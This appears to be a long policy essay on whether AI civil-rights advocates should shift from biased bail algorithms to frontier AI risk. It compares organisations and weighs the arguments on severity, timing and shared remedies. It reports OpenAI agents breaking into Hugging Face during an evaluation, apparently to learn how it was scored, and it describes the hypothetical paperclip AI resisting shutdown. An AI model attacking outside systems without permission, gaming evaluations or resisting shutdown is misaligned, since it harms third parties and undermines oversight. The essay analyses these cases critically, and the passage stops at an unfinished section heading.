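Partnership on AI explained in *Agents of Change*, a September 2025 blog post, that it took up agents because they act directly. A chatbot that fails may list the wrong restaurants, while an agent that fails may book one of them or release sensitive personal information. The organisation's AI safety team was therefore developing a framework for monitoring agents as they work. In a report published that month, it argued that the need for real-time checks depends on an action's stakes, whether it can be reversed, and what the agent's design allows it to do.

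This is a sensible reason to start work on agents but not to stop work on courts, and neither the blog post nor the list of priorities gives a reason to stop. The change in direction that the Partnership described in *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) was a move from principles to practice, which is more a change of method than of subject.

The Partnership's new subject also overlaps only partly with Encode's. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Partnership published guidance on releasing foundation models, and an agent built on a frontier model could contribute to a catastrophe. But many of the failures that concern the Partnership are ordinary commercial ones, such as a software tool deleting a company's database. Moving away from criminal justice was also a smaller change for the Partnership, because it had been one project among several, while for Encode it was the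 reason the group existed.

### Frontier AI as an addition

CDT is a nonprofit that defends civil rights and civil liberties in the digital world. The founders of its AI Governance Lab wanted from the start to reduce bias and to teach companies to build safety protocols into AI systems during development, according to *How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab want to shape the policy conversation*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

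In April 2025 CDT commented on a draft report about frontier models by a working group advising California. CDT (2025) supported the draft's call for developers to disclose how they test and control their models, and recommended that they publish enough detail about pre-release tests for independent experts to criticise and repeat them. It argued that a summary rating a model's risk as "low" or "medium" is of little use to anyone outside the company. It also recommended that California look for ways to give qualified outsiders access to models before release. Because companies now update their models often, and small updates can add up to a large change, CDT suggested reports at regular intervals as well as with each major release.

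CDT argued that the public, regulators and even researchers know too little about what advanced models can do, and would learn too slowly unless governments required companies to share information. It did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. It considered voluntary promises unreliable because companies may have more incentive to break them as models improve. A more capable model can earn more, so delaying its release to complete a report costs the company more. The report could also damage the company's reputation by revealing dangerous abilities.

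Critics of COMPAS had made a similar complaint about its secret formula. CDT drew directly on that older debate. Its sources included its own analysis of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination and a 2024 study of weak disclosures co-written by Alexandra Chouldechova, who had worked out the arithmetic of the COMPAS dispute. CDT already wanted outsiders to be able to inspect algorithms, so it could extend that demand to frontier models without first accepting that AI might escape human control.

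CDT has continued its older work on discrimination. *A Leading Source of Public Interest Expertise*, a 2025 email to supporters, described CDT's close involvement in negotiations over the Colorado law and research on plagiarism-detection software that had disproportionately affected marginalised students. It also advertised testimony on police use of facial recognition alongside a letter supporting protection for AI whistleblowers. CDT's *January U.S. Newsletter*, from 2026, covered advertising in chatbots and the privacy of AI health tools. It is hard to say how much CDT's balance of subjects has shifted without a publication from 2018 to 2020 for comparison.

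The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute with a long-standing criminal-justice programme, came to frontier AI by another route, its national-security work. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), which the centre published in October, argues that safeguards should cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) quote this argument in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* when they discuss the cyberattacks that unreleased models carried out during company tests in the summer of 2026. They identify Amos Toh as manager of the centre's Liberty and National Security Program. The criminal-justice programme is separate and still exists, so the centre could take a position on frontier AI without anyone having to give up work on courts. The centre is a weaker example than CDT, though,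 because this is a single brief and not yet a programme.

### The power of the AI industry

AI Now also took up a larger subject than bail, but it chose the companies that make AI. In *Artificial Power*, AI Now's main report of 2025, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that people already fighting corporate consolidation, economic injustice and rising authoritarianism must confront the AI industry or "lose the end game". On this view, a biased algorithm is one result of the wider problem that a few companies can decide how everyone else will live with AI.

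The AI Now Institute has since widened its programme, though bail tools are no longer prominent in it. It has published a policy toolkit for states and cities that want to stop the rapid expansion of data centres, and a report on how the demand for AI is undermining nuclear regulation. It still researches biometrics, inequality and surveillance.

The AI Now Institute works on safety, including the national-security risks of weakened AI safety frameworks, but it objects to how others describe the danger. In November 2026 it publicised an article in which Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, separated real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Khlaaf pointed to risk assessment, an established field with rigorous standards and methods. Two months earlier Amba Kak, another leader of the institute, had warned that the sense of crisis about AI might lead to checkbox certification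 instead of real oversight (Hendrix, 2026, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*).

AI Now and Encode can thus agree that the most powerful AI companies need outside supervision but disagree about its main purpose. AI Now's position has changed since 2018, but its use of the word "safety" doesn't mean it has shifted its focus to frontier risk.

### Organisations that stayed with discrimination

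The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 240 national organisations, responded to the new technology by adding staff and research capacity on its existing subject. It opened a Center for Civil Rights and Technology in September 2023, a month before Encode and the Future of Life Institute published their joint letter on licensing. Its president, Maya Wiley, later signed Encode's 2024 platform, which made demands on frontier AI. In December 2025, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Wiley appeared with members of Congress to reintroduce the AI Civil Rights Act. The coalition was evidently able to support other groups' demands on frontier AI without changing its own priorities.

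Those priorities are clear from The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission* (2026), which 29 other organisations signed that July. The signatories asked for compulsory bias tests, independent audits, privacy protections, and a right for individuals to sue. They also wanted Congress to write disparate-impact liability into law, so that a company can be liable when its system harms a protected group without justification, even if nobody can prove that it meant to discriminate. Without this rule, the signatories argued, companies would have a reason to avoid learning what their systems do. They opposed any preemption of state AI laws.

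The letter explains several ways a system can discriminate. A home-valuation model may learn from prices lowered by past racial exclusion. A hiring program may give too much weight to a skill that is useful but not essential. Predictive policing software can create a feedback loop by sending officers to an area and then treating the extra incidents they record as evidence of more crime.

However, the letter mentions policing only as an example. The signatories requested audits covering housing, employment, credit, education, insurance, health care and public benefits, but made no request about bail or sentencing. They also asked for retraining and better access to the jobs that AI creates. The audience, a commission on AI and the "innovation economy", partly explains this, and the coalition may raise courts elsewhere. But an organisation can evidently keep working on discrimination and still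 say less about criminal justice than it did in 2018.

The Leadership Conference's *New Poll Shows Overwhelming Support for Policies Preventing AI Discrimination and Bias* (2026) describes an online survey of 1,000 adults in May. Three-quarters supported making companies prove that the AI they use for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll does little to settle which subject advocates should put first, because people can support such a rule without thinking it matters more than rules on frontier AI. In August the coalition and seven allied groups were still pressing for a national standard, according to its *Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026).

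EPIC has followed a similar course. Its May notice, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), reported that legislators had removed companies' duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and reaffirmed EPIC's view that privacy and civil rights belong at the centre of AI policy. The notice concerns decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing, while EPIC's 2020 report was about people awaiting trial. The notice shows that EPIC still works on discrimination, but not whether it also works on frontier AI, so "kept the old subject" is a provisional description.

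### Groups that started with catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute, which called for the 2023 training pause, has moved the other way and now includes present harms in its grades for AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, assesses how eight companies manage "both immediate harms and catastrophic risks". Current harms are one of six categories, alongside existential safety, risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance, and public communication. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, recommended that Anthropic strengthen its safeguards on military use of its systems.

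A company's grade in this category contributes to a public comparison with its rivals, so the index does more than mention immediate harms in passing. But it covers leading AI developers, not the counties that buy risk tools or the firms that sell them. The institute has therefore taken up immediate harms from frontier companies, but not the problem that Encode left.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group better known for its work on advanced AI, signed the civil-rights letter of July 2026. This is a weaker sign of interest, since adding a name to someone else's letter takes little effort. Still, the evidence suggests that groups working on either subject can take up the other, even if criminal justice gains little from this.

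### Money and staff

Funding is a limited explanation for the change at these organisations. Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google, IBM and Microsoft provided the Partnership on AI's original multi-year grants and were already supporting it when it criticised bail algorithms, so their money alone cannot explain why it later stopped. Several of them sell agents, which may have given them an interest in the new subject, but that is an inference from their business and not from any record of what they asked for. A more direct link is a seed grant from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which helped pay for the Partnership's work on monitoring agents. The grant does not show whether a similar project on courts could have found funding.

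There is too little evidence to say whether donors across the field moved money from discrimination to frontier AI. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes grants for independent tests of frontier models, including tests of their ability to manipulate people. One donor's interest in frontier risk does not show that another abandoned civil rights, and total funding for both subjects could have grown. A useful answer would require comparing the same large funders' grants from about 2018 and 2026, sorted by subject, with grants for general running costs counted separately.

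Miranda Bogen, the founding director of CDT's AI Governance Lab, was previously a senior policy analyst at Upturn and then worked on measuring and reducing bias in AI products at Meta, according to Stand Together's speaker biography, *Miranda Bogen*. She also co-chaired the Partnership on AI's working group on fairness, transparency and accountability, according to IAPP's *Miranda Bogen*. CDT thus hired a specialist in discrimination to run a lab that covers both discrimination and catastrophic risk, which may be one reason why it kept working on discrimination.

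Such careers also complicate the comparison, because the field can shift as people change jobs, even if no organisation changes its subject. For example, a specialist in bail algorithms might leave one organisation for a frontier AI job at another.

### How unusual is Encode?

The table sets the early work of seven organisations beside their recent work.

| Organisation | Around 2018–2020 | 2025–2026 | Kind of change |
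|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Report on pretrial risk tools | Agents, assurance, foundation models, synthetic media, labour | Replaced the old subject, mostly with commercial AI |
| CDT | Not established | Frontier model testing and disclosure, discrimination law, police facial recognition | Added frontier AI |
| AI Now Institute | Joint comments on SB 10 | Industry power, data centres, nuclear regulation, surveillance | Broadened in another direction |
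| The Leadership Conference | Joint comments on SB 10 | Bias audits, liability for discrimination, jobs | Kept the old subject, with less on courts |
| EPIC | *Liberty at Risk* | State laws on discrimination, privacy | Kept the old subject, provisionally |
| Upturn | Joint comments on SB 10 | Not established | Cannot be placed |
| Data & Society | Not established | Signed the 2026 civil-rights letter | Cannot be placed |

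Data & Society is a research institute whose head, Janet Haven, also sat on the committee behind the Partnership on AI's 2026 priorities. A signature and a committee seat are not enough evidence of its own researchers' work to place it in any of the four groups.

None of the five organisations whose positions can be established went all the way from opposing bail algorithms to campaigning mainly on frontier AI, as Encode did. That shift is probably uncommon among large, established American groups, but five cases are too few to estimate a percentage, and a close look at Upturn or Data & Society could change this conclusion.

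The answer also depends on how one looks for cases. Starting with organisations that were prominent critics of algorithms in 2018 favours those with settled missions and enough money to survive until 2026. This approach can easily miss small groups that closed or that one founder could redirect. Starting with the groups now lobbying for frontier AI laws and tracing their histories backwards might turn up more cases like Encode, but would miss every group that never made the move. The American cases are also weak evidence about advocates elsewhere, who never had to respond to SB 10.

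Size and structure may help explain why Encode moved further than the others. Encode was young, and Revanur, who had founded and led it, could change its direction. The Leadership Conference speaks for hundreds of groups that joined it to defend civil rights, and Wiley could hardly make catastrophic risk its main subject without their consent. CDT and the Brennan Center are large enough to assign different subjects to different staff, while a team of ten has to choose between subjects more often.

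## What is the case for broadening the focus to frontier risks?

Advocates can point to the size of the possible harm, the time it takes to make rules, the continuity between bail algorithms and AI agents, and the remedies that both problems share. Each of these gives an organisation some reason to add frontier AI to its programme. But a team of ten that takes up a new subject usually has less time for its old one, and a good reason to work on frontier AI may not be enough to justify dropping criminal-justice bias. Only the first two arguments could justify that, and they would need extra assumptions that nobody has established for Encode or its peers.

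### Severity

1. The value of preventing a harm depends on its size and on how much the effort lowers its probability.
2. Frontier AI has at least a small chance of causing harm on a very large scale.
3. Good rules would lower that chance.
4. Work on such rules can therefore be worth more than preventing a smaller harm that is certain.

Suppose one policy would certainly save 100 lives, while another would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. The value of the second policy depends on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with.

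| Risk without the policy | Reduction in risk | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 |

The second policy is a hundred times as valuable as the first in the top row and a hundredth as valuable in the bottom row. The example counts only lives, so comparing a catastrophe with biased bail decisions would also require weighing deaths against months in jail. Critics have further objections about whose harm counts.

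US policymakers value an existing life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that if AI posed that risk over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3%.

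The argument from severity doesn't require special concern for the distant future. In most of the cases that Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending on prevention. They think democratic governments cannot rely on a prominent argument from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future generations, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. A civil-rights group can therefore accept the argument from severity while caring only about living people.

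*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a larger figure. It finds that even at the very low end of AI experts' risk estimates, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. But this calculation assumes that the spending would remove the risk entirely. No advocacy group can promise that, and the size of a risk is a poor reason to work on it if the work would barely reduce it.

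A more basic problem is that nobody knows which row of the table is right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that insurers can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents, and that scientists can infer how often large asteroids strike from thousands of small impacts. There is no comparable record for human extinction caused by AI, and no reliable theory for calculating the odds. Forecasters have to use their own judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a tournament in late 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records on other subjects. The 75th-percentile estimate among the experts was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate among the forecasters, even though participants had spent months trying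 to persuade one another.

Forecasters' track records do not show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster. They also argue that a government should explain to the public why it imposes burdensome restrictions, such as limits on openly released models, and that an unexplained guess is not enough.

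Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting website Metaculus, replies in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities are useful alongside scenarios and other methods, and that they make forecasters accountable because others can check whose predictions about AI progress were accurate. This is only partly convincing, since someone could predict AI progress accurately and still greatly overestimate the chance of extinction.

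A better reply is that the risk can matter even if the sceptical estimates are right. By Jones's method, eliminating the risk would be worth $38,000 per person at the forecasters' median estimate of 0.38%, or about $500 a year until 2100. At the AI experts' median, it would be worth about $3,900 a year. Both sums would shrink if the spending removed only part of the risk or if distant deaths counted for less, and some forecasters' estimates were close to zero. But ignoring the risk is justified only if one is confident that it is tiny, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to that confidence too. Some work on frontier AI can therefore be reasonable, even though the uncertainty makes it impossible to say how much is enough.

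### Timing

1. Legislatures often need years to write a law and put it into effect.
2. AI developers can produce a dangerous capability in months.
3. Some of the damage would be impossible to undo.
4. Legislators should therefore make the rules before the capability exists.

SB 10, for example, took 20 months to become law and never took effect.

AI's ability to attack computer networks has changed much faster. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it. By December two OpenAI models had broken into a much more secure simulated network in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had not planted a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra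 ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model's median run cost $168 and that the institute's chief executive had expected the test to last much longer.

The institute also measures how long human experts would take to do the cyber tasks that models can complete. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. SB 10 took 20 months to reach the governor's signature. At the faster rate, the tasks would become about 19 times as long in that time, though the trend may not continue.

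AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Legislators should not count on much warning when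 specialists with unusual access can be surprised.

A sceptic can reply that neither result shows an imminent catastrophe. The institute tested the OpenAI models without their cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the newer model a head start. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, though METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

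Early rules may also be bad. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest network, and both models defeated it the first time they were tested on it. A law tied to a particular test could become useless just as quickly. Rapid progress therefore supports duties that can remain useful as models improve, such as testing before release and telling a regulator the results, more than it supports detailed technical limits. In cybersecurity, part of the capability already exists, so legislators are no longer acting entirely in advance.

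The argument from timing is mainly about what to do first. It could justify moving staff from courts to frontier AI for a year if legislators were negotiating a bill that might not come up again. But postponing work on courts also does harm, because a person wrongly jailed this year will not get the time back. An organisation that relied only on this argument would also have to plan to return to courts once the urgent rules were in place.

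### Continuity

In 2020 Revanur already feared that society would gradually hand over authority to AI. In its general form, her concern applies both to bail tools and to much more powerful systems.

1. A court that relies on a risk score gives part of a decision to a system it may not understand.
2. Institutions have similar reasons, such as saving time and money, to give larger decisions to AI agents.
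3. As they do so, people become less able to notice and correct mistakes.
4. Someone who objects to handing over bail decisions therefore has reason to work on powerful agents too.

Many people who warn about existential risk see less of a connection. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that this separation depends on assuming there is only one route to disaster.

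Kasirzadeh calls that route decisive existential risk, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The standard example is a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes control of factories and energy supplies to make more paperclips, with each gain in resources making the next easier, and it stops people from switching it off because that would interfere with production.

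Accumulative existential risk has many smaller causes. AI systems damage different parts of society, the damage spreads and combines, and institutions gradually lose their ability to recover. Eventually a shock that a healthier society could have survived leads to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and violations of rights have weakened many countries. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust public information cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

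Bail algorithms fit Kasirzadeh's account only loosely. Kasirzadeh lists discriminatory profiling as a rights violation, but also notes that not every social risk has existential implications. Biased scores could weaken trust in courts, which could make a later emergency harder to manage, but Kasirzadeh does not trace these steps for bail or estimate how much they would matter.

The accumulative hypothesis needs more evidence. One objection is that past societies collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent. In the 2040 story, accumulated harms explain why the world fails to recover from an enormous cyberattack, but the story still needs the attack, which a bail tool could not carry out. Even on this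 view, then, the capabilities of frontier AI matter a great deal.

The sceptic's best reply is that the two kinds of system fail in different ways. A pretrial tool only adds up points to produce a score. It can't stop a judge from ignoring that score or a county from cancelling the contract. The danger comes from people who trust the score too much or from the arrest records it is based on. Loss of control over an AI agent would be partly a technical failure, and an expert on bail might know little about how to prevent it. People may delegate too much in both cases, but that does not make one problem an early stage of the other.

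For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh also recommends central control of advanced AI development, with international monitoring similar to the system for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, the recommendation is a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find. An organisation that accepts this view has a reason to take up frontier AI but also to keep working on courts, because someone has to keep watching for small failures if they help to make a disaster unrecoverable.

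### Shared remedies

1. Discrimination and catastrophic risk are both harder to prevent when only the developer knows how a system behaves.
2. Audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and transparency give outsiders some of that knowledge.
3. Campaigning for these measures therefore helps with both problems.

One test is whether the remedies would help a black defendant in Broward County who received a high COMPAS score but would not have been arrested again. Each could, but it would have to take a different form from the one designed for frontier AI.

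| Remedy | Typical form for frontier AI | Form that could help the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Test whether a model can assist with weapons or cyberattacks | Compare a tool's errors across racial groups before a county uses it |
| Incident reports | Tell a regulator about dangerous failures | Publish scores, detention decisions and later outcomes |
| Whistleblower protection | Protect employees of frontier developers | Protect employees of the vendor and the courts |
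| Transparency | Publish safety plans and test results | Show her the score, the inputs and the formula |

An audit could have helped most before the county adopted the tool. ProPublica's investigation was in effect an audit, but by then judges had seen thousands of scores. Even with an early audit, officials would have had to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable flags, and the audit would have helped the defendant only if they had then changed or rejected the tool.

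Transparency could have helped at her own hearing. If her lawyer had seen the inputs and the formula, he or she could have corrected a mistake in her record or shown how much an old arrest had raised the score. But the record would still have reflected uneven policing.

Incident reports are the worst fit for risk scores because a mistaken high score, unlike a power failure, may leave no trace. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody will find out whether the defendant would have stayed out of trouble. Such errors show up mainly in statistics about many people, including some whom judges released despite high scores. Whistleblower protection might have led someone to reveal COMPAS's secret formula, but ProPublica found the racial disparity in public records without a leak.

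Sceptics can therefore say that the remedies, despite their shared names, mostly help different people. A law that covers only frontier developers would not have helped this defendant, because Northpointe was not a frontier developer. She might have gained more from the individual hearing that critics of SB 10 demanded, which has no obvious equivalent for frontier AI.

The argument is more convincing as a claim about skills. An advocate who knows how a company can satisfy a weak disclosure rule without revealing much can use that knowledge in either field, as CDT has done. Some laws could also cover both kinds of system, as the licensing proposal from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute would have done. These are reasons for an organisation to add frontier AI to its existing work, since doing so would take fairly little extra work. But an organisation that stops working on courts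 cannot assume that the frontier AI laws it supports will protect the people it used to defend.

### When could frontier AI replace courts?

To justify broadening its focus, an organisation would need to believe that its next month of work would do more good on frontier AI than on courts. Jones's figures cannot settle this, because they concern a whole country's spending, not the effect of one more lobbyist. The comparison also depends on who else is doing the work. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, which suggests that more work there could be valuable. But few researchers are also lobbyists. Some large civil-rights groups also make fewer demands about courts now than in 2018, so an advocate who keeps working on bail may be hard to replace.

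The severity argument also has implications that most advocates don't accept. If only expected deaths mattered, Encode should probably drop its work on deepfakes and child safety too, since neither problem is likely to kill millions of people. Its continued work on them suggests that it also considers present harms and what it can realistically achieve. Both considerations could support keeping some work on courts.

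A team that cannot grow may still have to choose between subjects. But Encode was receiving larger grants when it dropped biased algorithms from its stated programme, which makes it harder to argue that it had money for only one.

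## What is the case against the shift?

Critics make four main objections: that a narrow definition of safety leaves out people whom algorithms already harm, that documented harm should come before forecasts, that talk of catastrophe serves AI companies, and that people harmed by courts and police had no say in the new agenda. Some of these objections apply to any work on frontier AI, while others apply only to a group that drops other work to do it. An objection is to frontier work itself if it would still apply to an organisation that hired new staff for frontier AI and kept everyone who was working on courts. The distraction claim, that frontier work takes attention or money from immediate harms, is a separate question of fact.

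### Who decides what counts as safety?

In 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which began with a principle on safe and effective systems. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that safety there included protection from discrimination and bias. Vice President Kamala Harris tried to keep this broad meaning in November 2023, when she spoke of threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023), policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was still uneasy because even this speech tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

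The best-known version of this objection is *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the Blueprint. They observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that AI safety's mainly technical agenda could not answer critical questions, and that limiting the current and potential dangers of advanced AI required a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. The effects of bail tools, for example, depend on how judges use them.

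Gebru and Torres (2024) go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, named after their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task, to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They argue that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI, whose systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity", they say, helps these builders evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because developers can write safety protocols for those.

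The historical argument is a weak criticism of advocates such as Encode. An idea's origins do not show whether it is false, and someone can worry about AI-driven cyberattacks without sharing any of these movements' hopes. The recommendation is more useful, although COMPAS had a defined task and still produced unequal errors. That task at least allowed ProPublica to compare the scores with later arrests, while a general-purpose model has no single outcome to check. But the recommendation is a reason to restrict frontier developers rather than leave them alone. Gebru and Torres criticize the people who both build these systems and define what "safe" means.

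### Discrimination in company safety frameworks

Companies' own documents offer a partial check on this objection. Since 2023 several frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they plan to respond. Bengio and colleagues report that most of these focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. Only a minority cover other subjects, such as unlawful discrimination at scale. In 2025 several developers added manipulation, misalignment and self-replicating models to their frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions that do not focus solely on catastrophe.

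NVIDIA makes AI chips and also publishes models. In its framework, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, list "at-scale discrimination" beside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, and name two public tests for biased language. They give each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

A hazard scores higher if it is frequent, permanent, sudden, hard to detect or random. The formula has no term for the number of people harmed, so it can produce surprising results. The following scores are hypothetical but use NVIDIA's scales.

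| Hazard | Frequency | Duration + speed of onset | Detectability + predictability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased summaries of job applications | 4 (high) | 2 + 0.5 (permanent, gradual) | 1 + 1 (hard to detect, uniform) | 20 |
| Help with a biological weapon | 1 (very low) | 2 + 2 (permanent, instantaneous) | 2 + 2 (latent, random) | 16 |

Here common discrimination outranks a rare mass-casualty attack. A formula that multiplied the chance of each harm by the number of deaths would rank the attack far above discrimination. The person who designs the formula can therefore largely decide which harm comes first, before anyone has measured either. NVIDIA also said that it was not developing frontier models at the time, so listing discrimination may have placed little burden on it.

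Cohere sells language models to businesses, and the first potential harm in its framework (Cohere, 2025) is that a model summarising résumés for hiring managers could lead them to discriminate. Cohere rates this harm as high in both likelihood and severity. It considers malware less likely in a business setting, though potentially more severe. It notes that its customers may have a legal duty not to discriminate, so its concern probably reflects its market as well as its ethics. Both exceptions also deal with the companies' own models, not the scoring tools that counties buy for their courts.

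*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Cohere only 10% for its classification of known risks. Its main criticism was that Cohere had excluded weapons and loss of control without the strong justification this requires. That is fair, since a company cannot dismiss harms that large just because they seem unlikely. The evaluation also asked Cohere to explain more fully why it had chosen subjects such as bias, "especially as they differ from industry standards". This request is less reasonable, because if most companies leave discrimination out, the few that include it have to defend being unusual.

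One reply is that separate categories are useful. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen requires different skills from auditing a hiring tool, and the law already forbids much discrimination. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, was harsher, calling it "totally absurd" to confuse existential risk with whether an image generator depicts enough women in headscarves. But his example is much easier to dismiss than a judge wrongly jailing someone.

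The philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for the broader definition, which includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy. It also argues that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. Under this definition, discrimination would count as a safety issue, but a small team would still need some other way to decide what to work on first.

The frameworks therefore support the factual part of the objection, though a company may test for bias elsewhere. They don't show that advocates have to adopt the companies' definition. Encode used a broader one in 2023, when its licensing proposal with the Future of Life Institute covered both bias and loss of control. The imagined organisation that kept its court staff could easily do the same.

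### Victims before forecasts

In its comments on the first draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, CDT (2024) contrasted evidence of "serious and potentially intractable bias" in existing models with theoretical risks that might be catastrophic in scope. It said the drafters were weighing probability against severity only implicitly, and asked them to do so more openly and with more regard to evidence. It also wanted the code to describe discrimination more broadly, without the qualifier "large-scale". The qualifier matters because a tool can violate the rights of a few hundred people in one county without causing large-scale harm.

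CDT asked for a fairer comparison. Cohere adopted a stricter rule and focused on risks that are "known, measured, or observable". Under this rule, it could leave out loss of control in February 2025.

That became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Lexie White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that two developments persuaded Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the industry had to slow down: the break-in and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

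The break-in had a real victim, and the agents acted against human intentions. But people could still stop them, so this was not a full loss of control, and no one died or went to jail because of it. Still, someone who accepts only observed risks now has to accept that agents can attack outside organisations without permission.

Other evidence from 2026 is less direct. In November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though experts said the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. This shows a capability but not yet a harm. White also reports a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. This is a forecast, so it is even further from observed evidence. The Hugging Face attack makes it somewhat more plausible but does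 not test it.

A rule that puts documented victims first also favours harms that leave records, such as the risk scores and arrests in Broward County. The rule works reasonably well for a danger that begins with small incidents, but badly if the first clear case is enormous.

The demand for evidence is therefore a much weaker objection to doing any work on frontier AI than it was in 2020. It is still almost as strong an objection to replacing older work, because nothing that happened in 2026 is evidence that biased tools misjudge fewer defendants. The imagined organisation could accept CDT's argument in full and still hire someone to work on rogue agents.

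### Does talk of catastrophe serve AI companies?

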